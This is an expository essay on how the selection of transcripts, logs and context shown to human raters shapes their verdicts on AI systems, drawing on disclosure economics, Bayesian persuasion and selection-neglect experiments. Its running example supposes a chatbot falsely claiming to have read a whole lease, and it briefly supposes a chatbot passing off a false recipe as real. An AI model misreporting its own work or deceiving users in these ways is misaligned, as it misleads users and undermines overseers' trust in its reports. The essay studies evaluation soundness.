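# How the choice of information shown to human raters affects their judgements of AI outputs

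## What raters are shown and who chooses it

Human evaluation of artificial intelligence means asking people to judge what an AI system has written or done. Developers pay raters to score their chatbots' answers, researchers recruit volunteers, visitors to public websites vote for the better of two replies, and companies or public bodies occasionally convene panels to say how a model should behave. Many of these people are lay raters, who have no specialist training for the judgements they are asked to make.

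A lay rater rarely sees the whole of an AI system. She works from a packet, which is everything she is given for one judgement: the case, some evidence about it, its context and the instructions. The curator, who decides what goes into the packet, can be the model's developer, an outside evaluator, an advocate with a point to prove or, in some set-ups, the AI system itself. Two equally careful and sensible raters can reach opposite verdicts on the same model because their packets differ.

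Suppose a consumer organisation asks a panel of thirty lay raters whether a chatbot is honest with its users. The panel could judge this in several ways.

### Kinds of rating task

In a single rating, a panel member reads one of the chatbot's answers and scores it, for example from 1 to 5 for honesty. Some chat applications offer only a thumbs up or down, while raters in the health-chatbot evaluation in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) chose Yes, Somewhat or No on each of four dimensions. For accuracy, they judged whether the information seemed correct based on general knowledge, so their ratings recorded impressions, which raters can form without a source to check against.

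In a pairwise comparison, raters see two answers to the same question side by side and judge which is better. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. For training, developers often reduce either scale to which answer won. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), raters tend to agree with one another more on comparisons than on absolute scores because the task is simpler. However, the winner may still be poor, since raters pick one even when both answers mislead the user. As Lambert notes, the winner is better only "relative to the alternatives shown".

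A rubric replaces the overall impression with a list of criteria, such as "admits what it has not checked". Experts often write the list. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that *Medmarks* (2026) describes, has 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians. Lay people can write criteria too. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) showed about 1,000 participants six ready-made criteria for each prompt (the user's message to a model). Participants weighted each criterion from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this") and could add their own.

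Panels and citizen juries also use these formats, but their members judge how a model behaves, or should behave, in general after reading only a handful of exchanges. Some panels deliberate and agree on a verdict. In others, members never meet and the organiser combines their individual answers. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) did this with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who each saw between five and twenty prompts and ranked four candidate replies to each prompt.

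### What the ratings are for

Ratings do the most to change a model when developers train on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer has a model write two or more answers to a prompt, and raters mark the better one. From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, a second system that gives any answer a numerical score $r$. Reinforcement learning, a way of adjusting a system towards whatever earns it a higher score, then shifts the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

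$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

The formula gives each answer a 50% chance of winning when their scores are equal, and gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance with a one-point lead and 88% with a two-point lead. It has no term for what the rater could not see. The lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* points out that the single score also reflects the influence of the interface and of how the comparison was framed. If raters reward a confident "I have checked everything" because nothing they were shown contradicts it, the reward model will score such claims highly whether or not they are true. Many teams now use AI feedback in place of human ratings, and outsiders do not know how much of each went into the latest models, as Lambert observes.

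Ratings also serve to compare models. On the public website Arena, a visitor types a prompt, votes between answers from two unnamed models, and sees the models' names only after voting. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site uses the same Bradley–Terry model to turn these votes into a ranking. Ratings can support public claims as well. OpenAI reported that its participants agreed about 80% of the time with rankings that one of its models had derived from the Model Spec, the company's written rules for model behaviour. It acknowledged that the prompts it had pre-selected shaped the feedback.

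### From behaviour to published verdict

The chatbot in the honesty panel example might hold a million conversations in a month, and it would behave in further ways in situations that have not come up yet. Even at this stage, choices affect what raters could be shown. Users decide what to ask, the developer decides what to log, and somebody decides which version of the model people use. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that submits a model may choose its system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message) and may test several unreleased variants before making one public.

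Someone selects the transcripts that raters see, for example forty from a million conversations. A transcript is the record of an exchange with a model or of the actions an AI agent took. The developer, a consumer organisation or an advocacy group with a file of complaints may make the selection. On Arena, the visitor writes the question and the site picks the two models that answer it.

In one of the forty exchanges, a user uploads a sixty-page lease and asks whether she would owe a fee for leaving early. The chatbot replies that it has read the whole lease and that there is no such fee. What should the panel see besides this exchange?

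- With the exchange alone, the answer looks clear and honest.
- With the lease attached, a rater can find the fee on page 41, and the answer looks like a mistake.
- A log of the chatbot's actions shows that it opened only the first twenty pages. Now it has made a false claim about its own work.
- A further line in the log shows that the file reader had told the chatbot, wrongly, that those twenty pages were the entire document. The claim is still false, but the charge of dishonesty is much weaker.

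Every version of this packet is accurate. The developer holds the log, and an outside evaluator can attach it only if the developer hands it over. If nobody attaches it, the panel depends on the chatbot's own account of what it did.

The organiser also chooses the instructions and the display, often together with the firm that supplies the raters. Asking whether the answer about the lease was correct is different from asking whether the chatbot misled the user. If the instructions define dishonesty as requiring intent to deceive, raters will accept conduct that they would condemn under a stricter definition. The log may sit beside the answer or behind a link that few people open. Lambert calls the design of rating interfaces "more of an art than a science", because researchers have not studied well how subtle changes affect the people who use them. Removing a model's name may not hide its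 identity, either. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare AI and human work on office tasks. They removed model names from the files but left each model's style unchanged, and they acknowledge that the graders may have recognised some of the models.

Panel members choose the rating, but only from the options on the form. A member who thinks she can't tell without the log needs an option that says so. If the form offers only "honest" and "dishonest", she has to pick one even though she is unsure.

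Selection continues after the raters finish, when the organiser turns their ratings into a result. Hitzig and colleagues used language models to filter out criteria that were unclear, contradictory or irrelevant, which left around 15,000 criteria across 986 prompts. They then made a shorter set with at most four compatible criteria per prompt, and they acknowledge that this set often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants. On the honesty panel, thirty people rating forty conversations produce 1,200 ratings, which the organiser's report might summarise as "honest in nine conversations out of ten" and a press release as "independent panel finds chatbot honest". A reader of the press release cannot tell which forty conversations the panel read, or whether anyone on it saw a log. Outsiders often know even less about ratings that go into training. Lambert writes that, as of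 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it.

### Choosing cases and choosing evidence

Two of these decisions are easy to confuse. Case selection determines which prompts, outputs or transcripts the panel judges, and evidence selection determines which facts about each case the panel sees.

Case selection can change what raters see even when every transcript is complete and genuine. Suppose, for illustration, that the chatbot makes a claim about its own work in 2% of its conversations and that a quarter of those claims are false. False claims then appear in five of every thousand conversations, and a random draw of forty will contain none about 82% of the time. If an advocacy group draws its forty only from conversations with such claims, the panel will see about ten false ones. The random draw is the better guide to an ordinary conversation,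 while the group's set is far better for learning how the chatbot reports on its own work. A panel that does not know which set it has cannot tell whether it has judged the chatbot's ordinary conversations or its reports on its own work.

Evidence selection determines what raters see about a single conversation. Adding or removing the log changes what the panel knows about the lease case, but not the case itself. Problems with evidence selection therefore need different remedies from problems with how conversations are chosen. Sampling conversations at random does not restore a missing log, and raters can't tell from one conversation's complete log how many others resemble it.

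A curator can also bias raters by leaving relevant material out of a packet, such as the log, or by adding irrelevant material. The curator might add the user's warm thank-you message, which she sent before she knew about page 41, or a note that the chatbot scored well on a law exam. Neither bears on whether the chatbot had read the lease. The curator can also add irrelevant cases. Adding thirty requests for recipes, in which honesty never comes up, to the forty conversations would raise the share that the panel passes as honest.

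Curators can disagree about what is irrelevant. One might cut the message from the file reader as technical clutter, to save the panel time, while another might consider it the decisive fact.

### Why somebody has to choose

There is too much material to show the panel everything. Reading a million conversations at five minutes each would take one person more than forty years of full-time work. Single cases can also be long. The tasks in Patwardhan and colleagues' study take a professional seven hours on average and come with up to 38 reference files.

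Longer evaluations cost more. In the same evaluation, a single comparison took a grader over an hour on average, and each model went through nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks. Those 1,980 comparisons would take roughly 2,000 hours of expert time per model, or less where a grader ranked several pieces of work in one sitting. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) draws on the same evaluation to put the time needed to review a piece of work at 109 minutes, which is 27% of the 404 minutes an expert takes to produce it. Simpler judgements are cheaper but still cost money. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* roughly estimates $1,000 or more per thousand judgements for human evaluation, against $10 to $50 when a language model does the judging, and Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000. With a fixed budget, a curator who attaches more evidence to each case can afford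 fewer cases.

Curators also remove information to protect privacy. The lease contains a name, an address and a rent, which the user never agreed to show to thirty strangers. Arena uses tools to remove personal and sensitive data before it shares conversations, and Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that need access to personally identifiable information. Redaction has a good motive, but it is still a way of selecting what raters see. If the fee on page 41 is a multiple of the rent and the curator has blacked out the rent, the panel can't tell how much the wrong answer might have cost the user.

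Hazardous content raises a harder problem, because the information raters need may be too dangerous to show them. If a user asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent and it presents a deliberately false recipe as real, an honesty panel could fairly be asked whether that was deception. To establish that the recipe is false, the panel would need the true one, which no responsible curator will supply, so it has to take an expert's word. Violent or sexual material raises a milder problem, since organisers have reason to spare raters some of what a model produced.

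Raters may also lack the expertise to understand the material. Few lay raters could say whether a clause headed "surrender premium" amounts to a fee for leaving early. Someone must explain it, and that explanation, which reflects its author's choices of emphasis, goes into the packet alongside the lease. Patwardhan and colleagues avoided this by using graders from the relevant occupation. An organiser who wants the public's view of a chatbot's honesty cannot do the same, because a panel of property lawyers would not represent the public.

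Someone has to choose what raters see, so it matters who chooses and by what rule. The consumer organisation might draw forty conversations at random from the full record and attach the same list of documents to each, or it might take the forty most recent complaints. Alternatively, the developer might send forty conversations it considers typical, each with the documents it considers relevant. Anyone can calculate how often a random sample of that size will miss a rare fault, and a sample of complaints is at least biased in an obvious direction. The developer's selection allows neither inference unless the developer also discloses how it picked the conversations.

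## What can be inferred from evidence that someone has chosen

A rater who receives forty conversations from a developer can see what is in them, but she may know little about how the developer picked them. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, she has to consider both the content of the conversations and how they were selected. The rule describes how a rater who made no reasoning errors would revise her beliefs, and experiments are needed to find out how closely real people follow it.

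### The probability of being shown the evidence

Suppose the rater is judging one of two models, A or B, and does not know which. She sees some evidence E. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{shown } E)}{P(B \mid \text{shown } E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{shown } E \mid A)}{P(\text{shown } E \mid B)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds before she saw anything. The last is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one model over the other. If it equals 1, she has learned nothing about which model she is judging.

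The probabilities in the likelihood ratio are those of being *shown* E. It is easy to use the probability that E exists somewhere in the developer's files instead, and this gives wrong answers whenever somebody has picked what to show. The correct likelihood for model A is:

$$P(\text{shown } E \mid A) = \sum_{R} P(R \mid A)\, P(\text{curator shows } E \mid R)$$

Here R is a complete record of what the model did, and the sum is over every record it might have produced. The factor P(R | A) depends on the model. The other factor is the curator's selection rule, the chance that he would show E if R were the full record. Under random sampling, that chance rises with the share of the record that looks like E, so E is informative about the model. If the curator would find and show E whatever the record contained, the likelihood is 1 for both models, so even genuine, complete transcripts can provide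 no evidence of which model produced them.

### Twenty clean transcripts

Suppose model A breaks a certain rule in 5% of its transcripts and model B in 1%, and the rater initially thinks the two are equally likely to be the model she is evaluating. She reads twenty transcripts and finds no violations.

If the twenty were drawn at random, model A had a 0.95²⁰ = 0.36 chance of producing a clean set and model B a 0.99²⁰ = 0.82 chance. A clean set is about 2.3 times as likely from B, so she should now put the probability of B at about 70%.

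If a developer chose the twenty transcripts from thousands, it could have found twenty clean ones from either model. Both likelihoods are then practically 1, so their ratio is too, and the probability of B stays at 50%. The table shows that far fewer spare transcripts are enough to make the evidence uninformative, if the developer shows twenty clean ones whenever it has them.

| Transcripts to choose from | Chance of a clean twenty, model A | Chance of a clean twenty, model B | Ratio in favour of B |
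|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 2.3 |
| 21 | 72% | 98% | 1.4 |
| 22 | 91% | 99.9% | 1.1 |
| 25 | 99.9% | nearly 100% | 1.0 |

The rater often won't know whether the transcripts were chosen or drawn at random. If she gives each possibility a 50% chance, the ratio falls from 2.3 to about 1.3. Seeing a clean set should also raise her probability that somebody chose the transcripts from 50% to 63%, because chosen sets are always clean and random ones often aren't.

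Random sampling also lets her set an upper bound on the violation rate without comparing particular models. If the true rate is p, the probability that twenty random transcripts are all clean is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 13.9%. Any higher rate would produce a clean set less than one time in twenty, so the 95% upper bound is about 14%. This bound is loose, and lowering it to 1% would take about 300 random transcripts, all clean.

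Chosen transcripts give no such bound, because a developer can probably find a clean set even when the violation rate is high. If a model broke the rule half the time, a developer with a thousand conversations would still have about 500 clean ones to choose from. If the rater knew that the developer had exactly a thousand, the same 5% test would exclude only violation rates above about 98.7%. If she didn't know how many it had, she could exclude only a rate of 100%.

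Chosen transcripts can still prove that something happens. If an advocacy group searches a million conversations and finds ten false claims, they disprove a developer's statement that its chatbot never makes them, but they give almost no information about how often it does. A violation would be more surprising in a set of twenty transcripts that the rater believes the developer picked to flatter its model, because it would mean that the developer either could not find twenty clean ones or was not choosing them in the way the rater supposed.

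### The disclosure argument

The rater could assume that any information the developer left out is unfavourable. In 1981 two economists showed that such suspicion can force a seller to reveal everything he knows under certain conditions.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes that hold anything from zero to 100. The seller knows the number and may say as little as he likes, but he cannot lie. If he says that a box has at least six apples, buyers conclude that it has exactly six, because if it had seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. He therefore gains nothing by being vague, and he states the number.

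Economists call this process unravelling, and it would work the same way for AI developers. Suppose four developers have measured violation rates of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% for their models and can publish certified figures. If the public assumed that a silent developer was average, at 9%, the developers at 1% and 5% would publish to show they were better. The average among the silent would then be 15%, so the developer at 10% would publish too. Only the developer at 20% would stay silent, and everyone could work out its rate.

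Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data but cannot misreport it. The salesman could always disclose everything, so the report he prefers must leave the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as full disclosure would. But a rational buyer's estimates are correct on average, so some could be too high only if others were too low. The buyer's estimates must therefore be the same as under full disclosure, and the salesman in effect discloses everything that matters to the buyer.

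The argument works even if the buyer has no experience of the seller. Grossman considered a seller who will never meet his customers again and so has the most to gain from misleading them. But the argument depends on several other conditions, and each can fail when raters judge AI outputs.

- The sender cannot lie, and the receiver can check his statements at no cost. A count of oranges in a box qualifies. A promise that a product will "make the buyer happy" does not, as Grossman notes. Raters can check a quotation from a lease, but they can't check a developer's note that the attached conversations are typical.
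- The receiver can detect that something is missing. Milgrom acknowledges that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A rater who has never heard of action logs won't notice that her packet lacks one.
- The sender has the information, and the receiver knows that he has it. A developer may not have kept a log or measured a violation rate, and outsiders usually cannot find out.
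- The receiver knows what the sender wants. Every seller of apples wants a higher price, but a rater hired through an outside firm may not know who assembled the packet or which verdict that person hoped for. If the curator cut a passage to protect a user's privacy, its absence is not bad news about the model.
- Disclosure is cheap to make and to take in. Grossman sets aside the case of a doctor who could explain his work on ulcers only by giving the patient four years of medical training. A sixty-page lease is a milder version of the same problem.
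- The receiver draws the sceptical conclusion and is free to act on it. If the instructions tell a panel to judge only the material provided, it cannot mark a model down for a missing log, however suspicious its members are.

The unravelling stops if the receiver is unsure whether the sender has anything to disclose. Grubb (2011) explains in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence* that a sender with bad news can then stay silent and pass for one who has no news. Take 100 conversations like the one about the lease, in half of which the chatbot made a false claim about its work. Suppose the developer kept logs for half of each kind and releases only the favourable ones. The panel sees 25 favourable logs. Of the 75 conversations without a log, 50 contain a false claim. A missing log should therefore raise the panel's estimate of the probability of a false claim from a half to two-thirds, well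 short of certainty. If the panel knew that the developer kept logs for 90% of each kind, a missing log should raise it to 91%.

The developer therefore benefits when raters know little about its record-keeping. Grubb adds that over repeated dealings, senders try to build a reputation for disclosing little, sometimes by withholding good news as well as bad. A developer that never released any logs, even favourable ones, would give raters no reason to treat a missing log as bad news.

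Grossman argues that a warranty can replace disclosure when buyers cannot check quality before they buy. A buyer does not need to know how likely a car is to break down if the seller will fully compensate her when it does, and she can take anything less than a full warranty as a sign of poor quality. An AI developer could likewise promise to pay for every violation that somebody later finds. The promise would cover only failures that outsiders can recognise when they happen, and nobody may ever discover a false claim about reading a lease.

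### The best items from a larger pool

A panel with time for only twenty transcripts cannot read everything, even if the developer discloses it all. Milgrom also considered this case, with a buyer who can absorb only k of the seller's N pieces of data. In one equilibrium (a situation in which neither side would gain by changing its strategy), the seller shows the k most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one she saw. This assumption is informative when the evidence is graded. If a developer shows twenty essays with marks between 70 and 95, the panel can infer that the remaining essays have marks of 70 or less. But if the developer shows twenty clean transcripts, the panel learns nothing about the rest, which could be equally clean or much worse.

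Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, asked when the best items from a larger pool are more informative than the same number of random ones. In the simplest version of their model, each score is the true quality θ plus some random noise, and the evaluator sees only the highest of k scores. That score is at most x only if all k of them are, so

$$P(\text{highest score} \le x) = F(x-\theta)^k$$

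where F(e) is the probability that the noise is at most e. An evaluator who knows k and F can work out how much selection has inflated the score on average, and subtract it. Selection then helps or harms her according to how widely the highest scores vary around their own average.

Whether the best of several scores is more informative than a random one depends on how often the noise produces extremely high scores. With normal (bell-curve) noise, such scores are rare, so the best scores vary less than random ones. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten scores is on average 1.54 above the true quality, with a standard deviation of 0.59. Once the evaluator subtracts 1.54, it is a more precise measurement than a random score. Exponential noise has a longer upper tail, and the standard deviation of the best of ten rises from 1 to about 1.24, so the evaluator would do better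 with a random score. Di Tillio and colleagues identify the boundary between these cases as the Gumbel distribution, for which selection raises scores without changing their spread.

If the noise is normally distributed, the true quality can be inferred from the best score in a pool, with an error that shrinks to zero as the pool grows. An evaluator for whom reading takes effort may therefore do better by looking at one item chosen by the sender than by asking for everything, provided that the sender can easily search a large pool. Some examiners already use this kind of selection. In France, candidates for teaching posts who sit the *agrégation*, a competitive examination, draw two subjects at random and present the one they prefer.

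A developer's selection can therefore be useful to raters. Raters who want to know how well a model writes may learn more from the best of exactly ten attempts than from one random attempt. However, the simple model assumes that a better system shifts all the scores up by the same amount. Two systems whose best essays are equally good may differ greatly in how often they invent a source, and the best essays will not reveal this. The main results also assume scores on a continuous scale, so they do not show that the twenty clean transcripts are informative.

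The form of the selection rule also matters. A developer might show the best of ten answers, or one drawn at random from those above a fixed quality bar. The two practices could look much alike to a rater. Di Tillio and colleagues show that, when noise is normally distributed, picking the best helps the evaluator while applying a bar harms her. She knows that the best of ten beat nine others, but she can't tell how many answers failed to clear the bar.

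All the benefits depend on the evaluator knowing that the evidence was selected and roughly how large the pool was. Slight uncertainty about the pool's size does little harm, but greater uncertainty tends to leave her worse off. On Arena, a reader who doesn't know how many unreleased variants a company tried can't tell how much of the winner's score is due to luck.

Di Tillio and colleagues also consider an evaluator who mistakes the best of k scores for a random draw. She is always worse off than an evaluator who allows for the selection, but not always worse off than if she had seen a random draw. Suppose the sender picks the better of two scores, the noise is symmetric, and she was evenly balanced between accepting and rejecting beforehand. Then the harm from accepting more bad candidates is exactly offset by the benefit of rejecting fewer good ones. As the pool grows, she ends up accepting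 nearly everyone, and her decisions become no better than if she had seen no evidence.

When two opposed parties select the evidence, they can cancel each other's influence. Di Tillio and colleagues model a judge who relies on one juror's opinion after the prosecution and the defence each remove the same number of jurors. The prosecution removes the most lenient jurors and the defence removes the most severe, which leaves the juror in the middle. If the noise is normally distributed, that juror's opinion is more informative than a randomly chosen juror's.

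### Persuasion by a truthful curator

A curator who chooses which test to run can influence the receiver's verdict even if he publishes every result truthfully and she knows exactly how he produced it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) demonstrates this with a prosecutor and a judge.

The judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty. She wants to reach the right verdict and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth. He chooses the investigation, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and he must by law report the full outcome. Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always uncovered the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants.

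The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate investigation. His best choice reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and all 30 get a guilty report. Of the 70 who are innocent, 30 get a guilty report and 40 an innocent one. When the judge reads a guilty report, Bayes' rule gives her:

$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{guilty report}) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \frac{3}{7}} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5$$

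This just reaches her threshold, so she convicts 60 defendants out of 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. If the test flagged any more of the innocent, the probability that a flagged defendant is guilty would drop below 50% and she would convict nobody.

The judge makes no error of reasoning in this example, but only the prosecutor gains from the investigation. If the judge had acquitted everyone, she would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. With the reports, she convicts 60 defendants, 30 of them correctly, and correctly acquits the other 40, so she is again right in 70 cases.

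Under Bayes' rule, the prosecutor cannot raise the judge's average belief in guilt. Averaged over the possible reports, her belief must equal the one she started with, as it does here (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). He gains because her verdict switches from acquittal to conviction at 50%. He raises her belief to exactly 50% in as many cases as possible and lets it fall to zero in the rest, which loses him no convictions because she would have acquitted those defendants anyway. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that the sender gains if there is something he would want the receiver to know and a slight change in her belief would not alter her decision. If the judge already thought guilt more likely than not, the prosecutor would do best not to investigate.

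A developer could construct a similar test from ordinary decisions about the packet. Suppose a panel thinks there is a 30% chance that a chatbot reports honestly on its own work, and will approve it if that chance reaches 50%. The developer proposes to show the panel randomly drawn conversations without the action logs. An honest chatbot always passes, while a dishonest one passes three times in seven because the text does not always contradict its false claims. If the developer publishes every result, the panel will approve 60% of such chatbots, twice as many as are honest, even if every member knows what the logs would have added.

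The example assumes that the prosecutor commits to reporting the test's result before he knows it. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to settings where this is realistic, such as clinical trials that must be registered before anyone is enrolled. They also prove that a weaker assumption is enough. If the sender can hide results but not falsify them, and the receiver knows which test he ran, the outcome is the same, because her suspicion of silence again leads him to disclose the results. A sender who must publish every result therefore still has the advantage of choosing the test.

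The advantage depends on the receiver trusting the report. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank sometimes issues its official report and sometimes a message chosen by the political leader, and the firm reading it cannot tell which it is. Suppose the prosecutor could likewise replace an unwelcome report some of the time. Whenever he could, he would replace it with a guilty one. If reports were genuine 80% of the time, he could still obtain convictions in 60% of cases, but only with an official test that flagged 29% of the innocent instead of 43%. If they were genuine less than four-sevenths of the time, the judge would never convict, because no official test would be strict enough to make up for the replacements.

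The prosecutor also has to know how sceptical the judge is. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies an inexperienced prosecutor who does not know the prior probability of guilt, although the judge does. In the original example, if the judge instead believes that only 20% of defendants are guilty, a guilty report from the same investigation raises the probability to just 37%, and she acquits everyone. The prosecutor would have won convictions in 40% of cases with an investigation that flagged a quarter of the innocent.

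## How people judge when they know evidence is missing

A rater who followed Bayes' rule would allow for whatever the curator had left out. Psychologists and economists have tested how far ordinary people do this, in experiments that tell participants plainly that they are seeing only part of the evidence. Participants usually show selection neglect, which means they judge from what they saw and allow too little for how it was chosen and what is missing.

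### Predicting a jury after reading one side

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students at San Jose State University six short legal disputes, two civil, two criminal and two over child custody. In one, a union representative sued a drugstore for false arrest. He had refused to stop talking to employees on the shop floor, and the manager had him handcuffed for trespassing. Each case came with a paragraph of background and a paragraph or two of argument from each side.

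One group read both sides, voted for one of them, and then predicted how many of 20 other fully informed readers had voted for the plaintiff. The rest made the same prediction after reading only the background, or the background and one side's arguments.

The design made it easy for participants to allow for the missing side. They repeatedly heard and read that the jurors had seen both sides. They knew that the side they saw was chosen at random, so they had no reason to think it was the better one. The arguments also added no facts to the background. For example, anyone who read the drugstore's defence, that the union contract let it restrict such visits, already knew the obvious reply, that the store had never enforced the rule before.

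| What participants read | Predicted votes for the plaintiff, out of 20 | Width of the 90% range, in votes | Average error, in votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 10.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Plaintiff's side | 12.3 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| Defendant's side | 9.5 | 10.3 | 3.6 |
| Both sides | 11.3 | 11.1 | 3.6 |

People who read the plaintiff's side predicted 2.8 more votes for the plaintiff than people who read the defendant's side. The gap ranged from half a vote to almost six across cases. It tended to be widest where both sides had strong and evenly matched arguments, though six cases are too few to establish the pattern.

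Brenner and colleagues measured bias relative to the predictions of the fully informed group, which were themselves too high. The errors in the table's source data imply that between nine and ten jurors in 20 sided with the plaintiff. Readers of the defendant's side were therefore about right on average, but only because the arguments they read happened to lower their predictions towards the true result.

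Participants also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the real number of votes. Those who had read only one side gave slightly narrower ranges than those who had read both (10.4 votes on average against 11.1), although knowing that half the arguments were missing should have made their ranges wider. As participants worked through the cases, the one-sided readers' ranges narrowed, while those of the other group widened.

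Brenner and colleagues explain this by saying that people seem to base their confidence on how consistent the evidence is, and arguments from one side conflict less than arguments from both. Brenner and colleagues contrast their result with an older study by Oskamp, in which participants received further information that mostly agreed with what they already had. Their confidence rose, but their accuracy hardly changed. If raters behave the same way, a developer that sends forty flattering transcripts when twenty would have been enough will make the panel more confident in its verdict but no more accurate.

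Another experiment replaced the written arguments with video. Actors playing lawyers argued the two civil cases for nearly four minutes a side, and 203 students watched. The students predicted an average of 12.6 votes for the plaintiff after hearing only the plaintiff's lawyer, 7.7 after hearing only the defendant's, and 9.9 after hearing both. The gap between the two one-sided averages was 4.9 votes, compared with 2.8 in the first experiment.

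The increase should not be attributed entirely to video. The written versions of these two cases had already produced an average gap of 3.6 in the first experiment, and the gap was 7.1 when Stanford students later read the same two cases on paper. The video result does show that the bias persists with longer, spoken arguments.

### Rating the unseen side first

Those Stanford students took part in the fourth experiment, which tested a remedy. Each of the 149 participants read the plaintiff's side of one civil case and the defendant's side of the other. Half made their predictions straight away. The other half first rated how strong they expected the missing side's arguments to be compared with the ones they had read, on a five-point scale from "much weaker" to "much stronger".

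The question gave them no new information, but it cut the gap from 7.1 votes to 2.7. In one case, readers of the defendant's side predicted 5.9 votes for the plaintiff without the question and 10.1 with it. Readers of the plaintiff's side predicted 15.7 without it and 13.9 with it.

Brenner and colleagues infer that the bias comes mainly from failing to consider the other side at all. Participants gave the unseen side an average rating of 2.8 on a scale where 3 meant that the two sides were equally strong. The rating would have been much lower if they had thought the other side's case was weak. Most participants also understood the general principle when asked, with 60% saying they would be more confident after seeing both sides and only 25% saying they would be less confident.

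More than a third of the gap remained even with the question, and some of the question's effect may have come from participants guessing what the experimenters wanted. Brenner and colleagues suggest that asking people to write out the missing arguments might reduce the bias further, but they did not test this.

### Averaging the numbers on the screen

Nobody can calculate how a jury ought to vote, so we can't tell from the legal cases exactly how much weight participants gave to what they hadn't read. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) used a task with a correct answer. A computer at the University of Bonn drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average of the six. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side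 of 100 they had guessed, adding numbers from the other side only if needed to make up three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start.

In one round the first number was 150. A participant who guessed "high" then saw 110, 150 and 110, while two numbers stayed hidden. Since the computer would have shown anything above 100, each hidden number had to be 50, 70 or 90, which makes 70 on average. The best estimate was therefore:

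$$\frac{150+110+150+110+70+70}{6} = 110$$

Averaging only the four visible numbers gives 130. Participants' mean answer was 119.4, almost halfway between 130 and the control group's mean of 109.8. The control group saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each hidden one, and its answers show that the arithmetic was not too hard.

On average, participants corrected about halfway for the hidden numbers in all eight rounds, but few individuals did so consistently. Across three versions of the task, 60% of participants were best described as either correcting fully for the hidden numbers or ignoring them. A panel's mean rating could hide the same kind of split, with some members allowing for a missing log and others never thinking of it.

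Enke then asked why people ignore the hidden numbers. They might know about them and be unable to correct for them, or the numbers might never come to mind. Several variations of the task favour the latter explanation:

- When the computer chose the visible numbers at random, there was no selection to correct for. Participants only had to count each hidden number as 100, the average of all the possible values. Neglect was about as common as before.
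- In another version every hidden number was a 70, so correcting was easy, but the visible numbers were either simple (all 130) or awkward (104, 114, 148). Awkward numbers produced more neglect, although participants spent longer on them.
- A hint to pay attention to the draws that were not on the screen cut neglect. On a scale where 0 is a full correction and 1 is none, the median fell from 0.50 to 0.10 and the mean from 0.50 to 0.30.

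When Enke asked participants directly for the average of numbers drawn only from above or only from below 100, almost 80% answered correctly. They had the knowledge they needed but did not use it, much like the Stanford students who rated the other side as nearly equal once a question made them think about it. The hint didn't eliminate neglect, however, so some participants probably also struggled with the logic.

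Feedback had no measurable effect. In one version, participants completed six extra tasks beforehand and learned the true average and what their answer would have earned, but they still neglected the hidden numbers as much as everyone else. In an earlier set of similar experiments, which produced the same main results with 15 draws instead of six, participants could also see the answers of two others who had received the same information, but mostly kept their own. This is mildly discouraging for panels that hope to correct such errors by deliberation, though these participants exchanged only numbers, not reasons.

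People also neglect missing evidence when they learn from the experience of others. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong evidence of this bias in an investment game, and it was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. This makes sense if people see outcomes only for funded projects, because good investors avoid bad projects and so the visible outcomes look better. A set of transcripts might mislead raters in the same way, and might mislead them more if its curator is better at spotting failures in advance.

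### What people infer from silence

In Enke's task, a fixed rule hid the numbers, but a developer that withholds a log may have a motive. The disclosure argument holds that raters should then treat the missing log as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game. A sender chose whether to reveal private information to a receiver, who had to act without it if the sender kept quiet.

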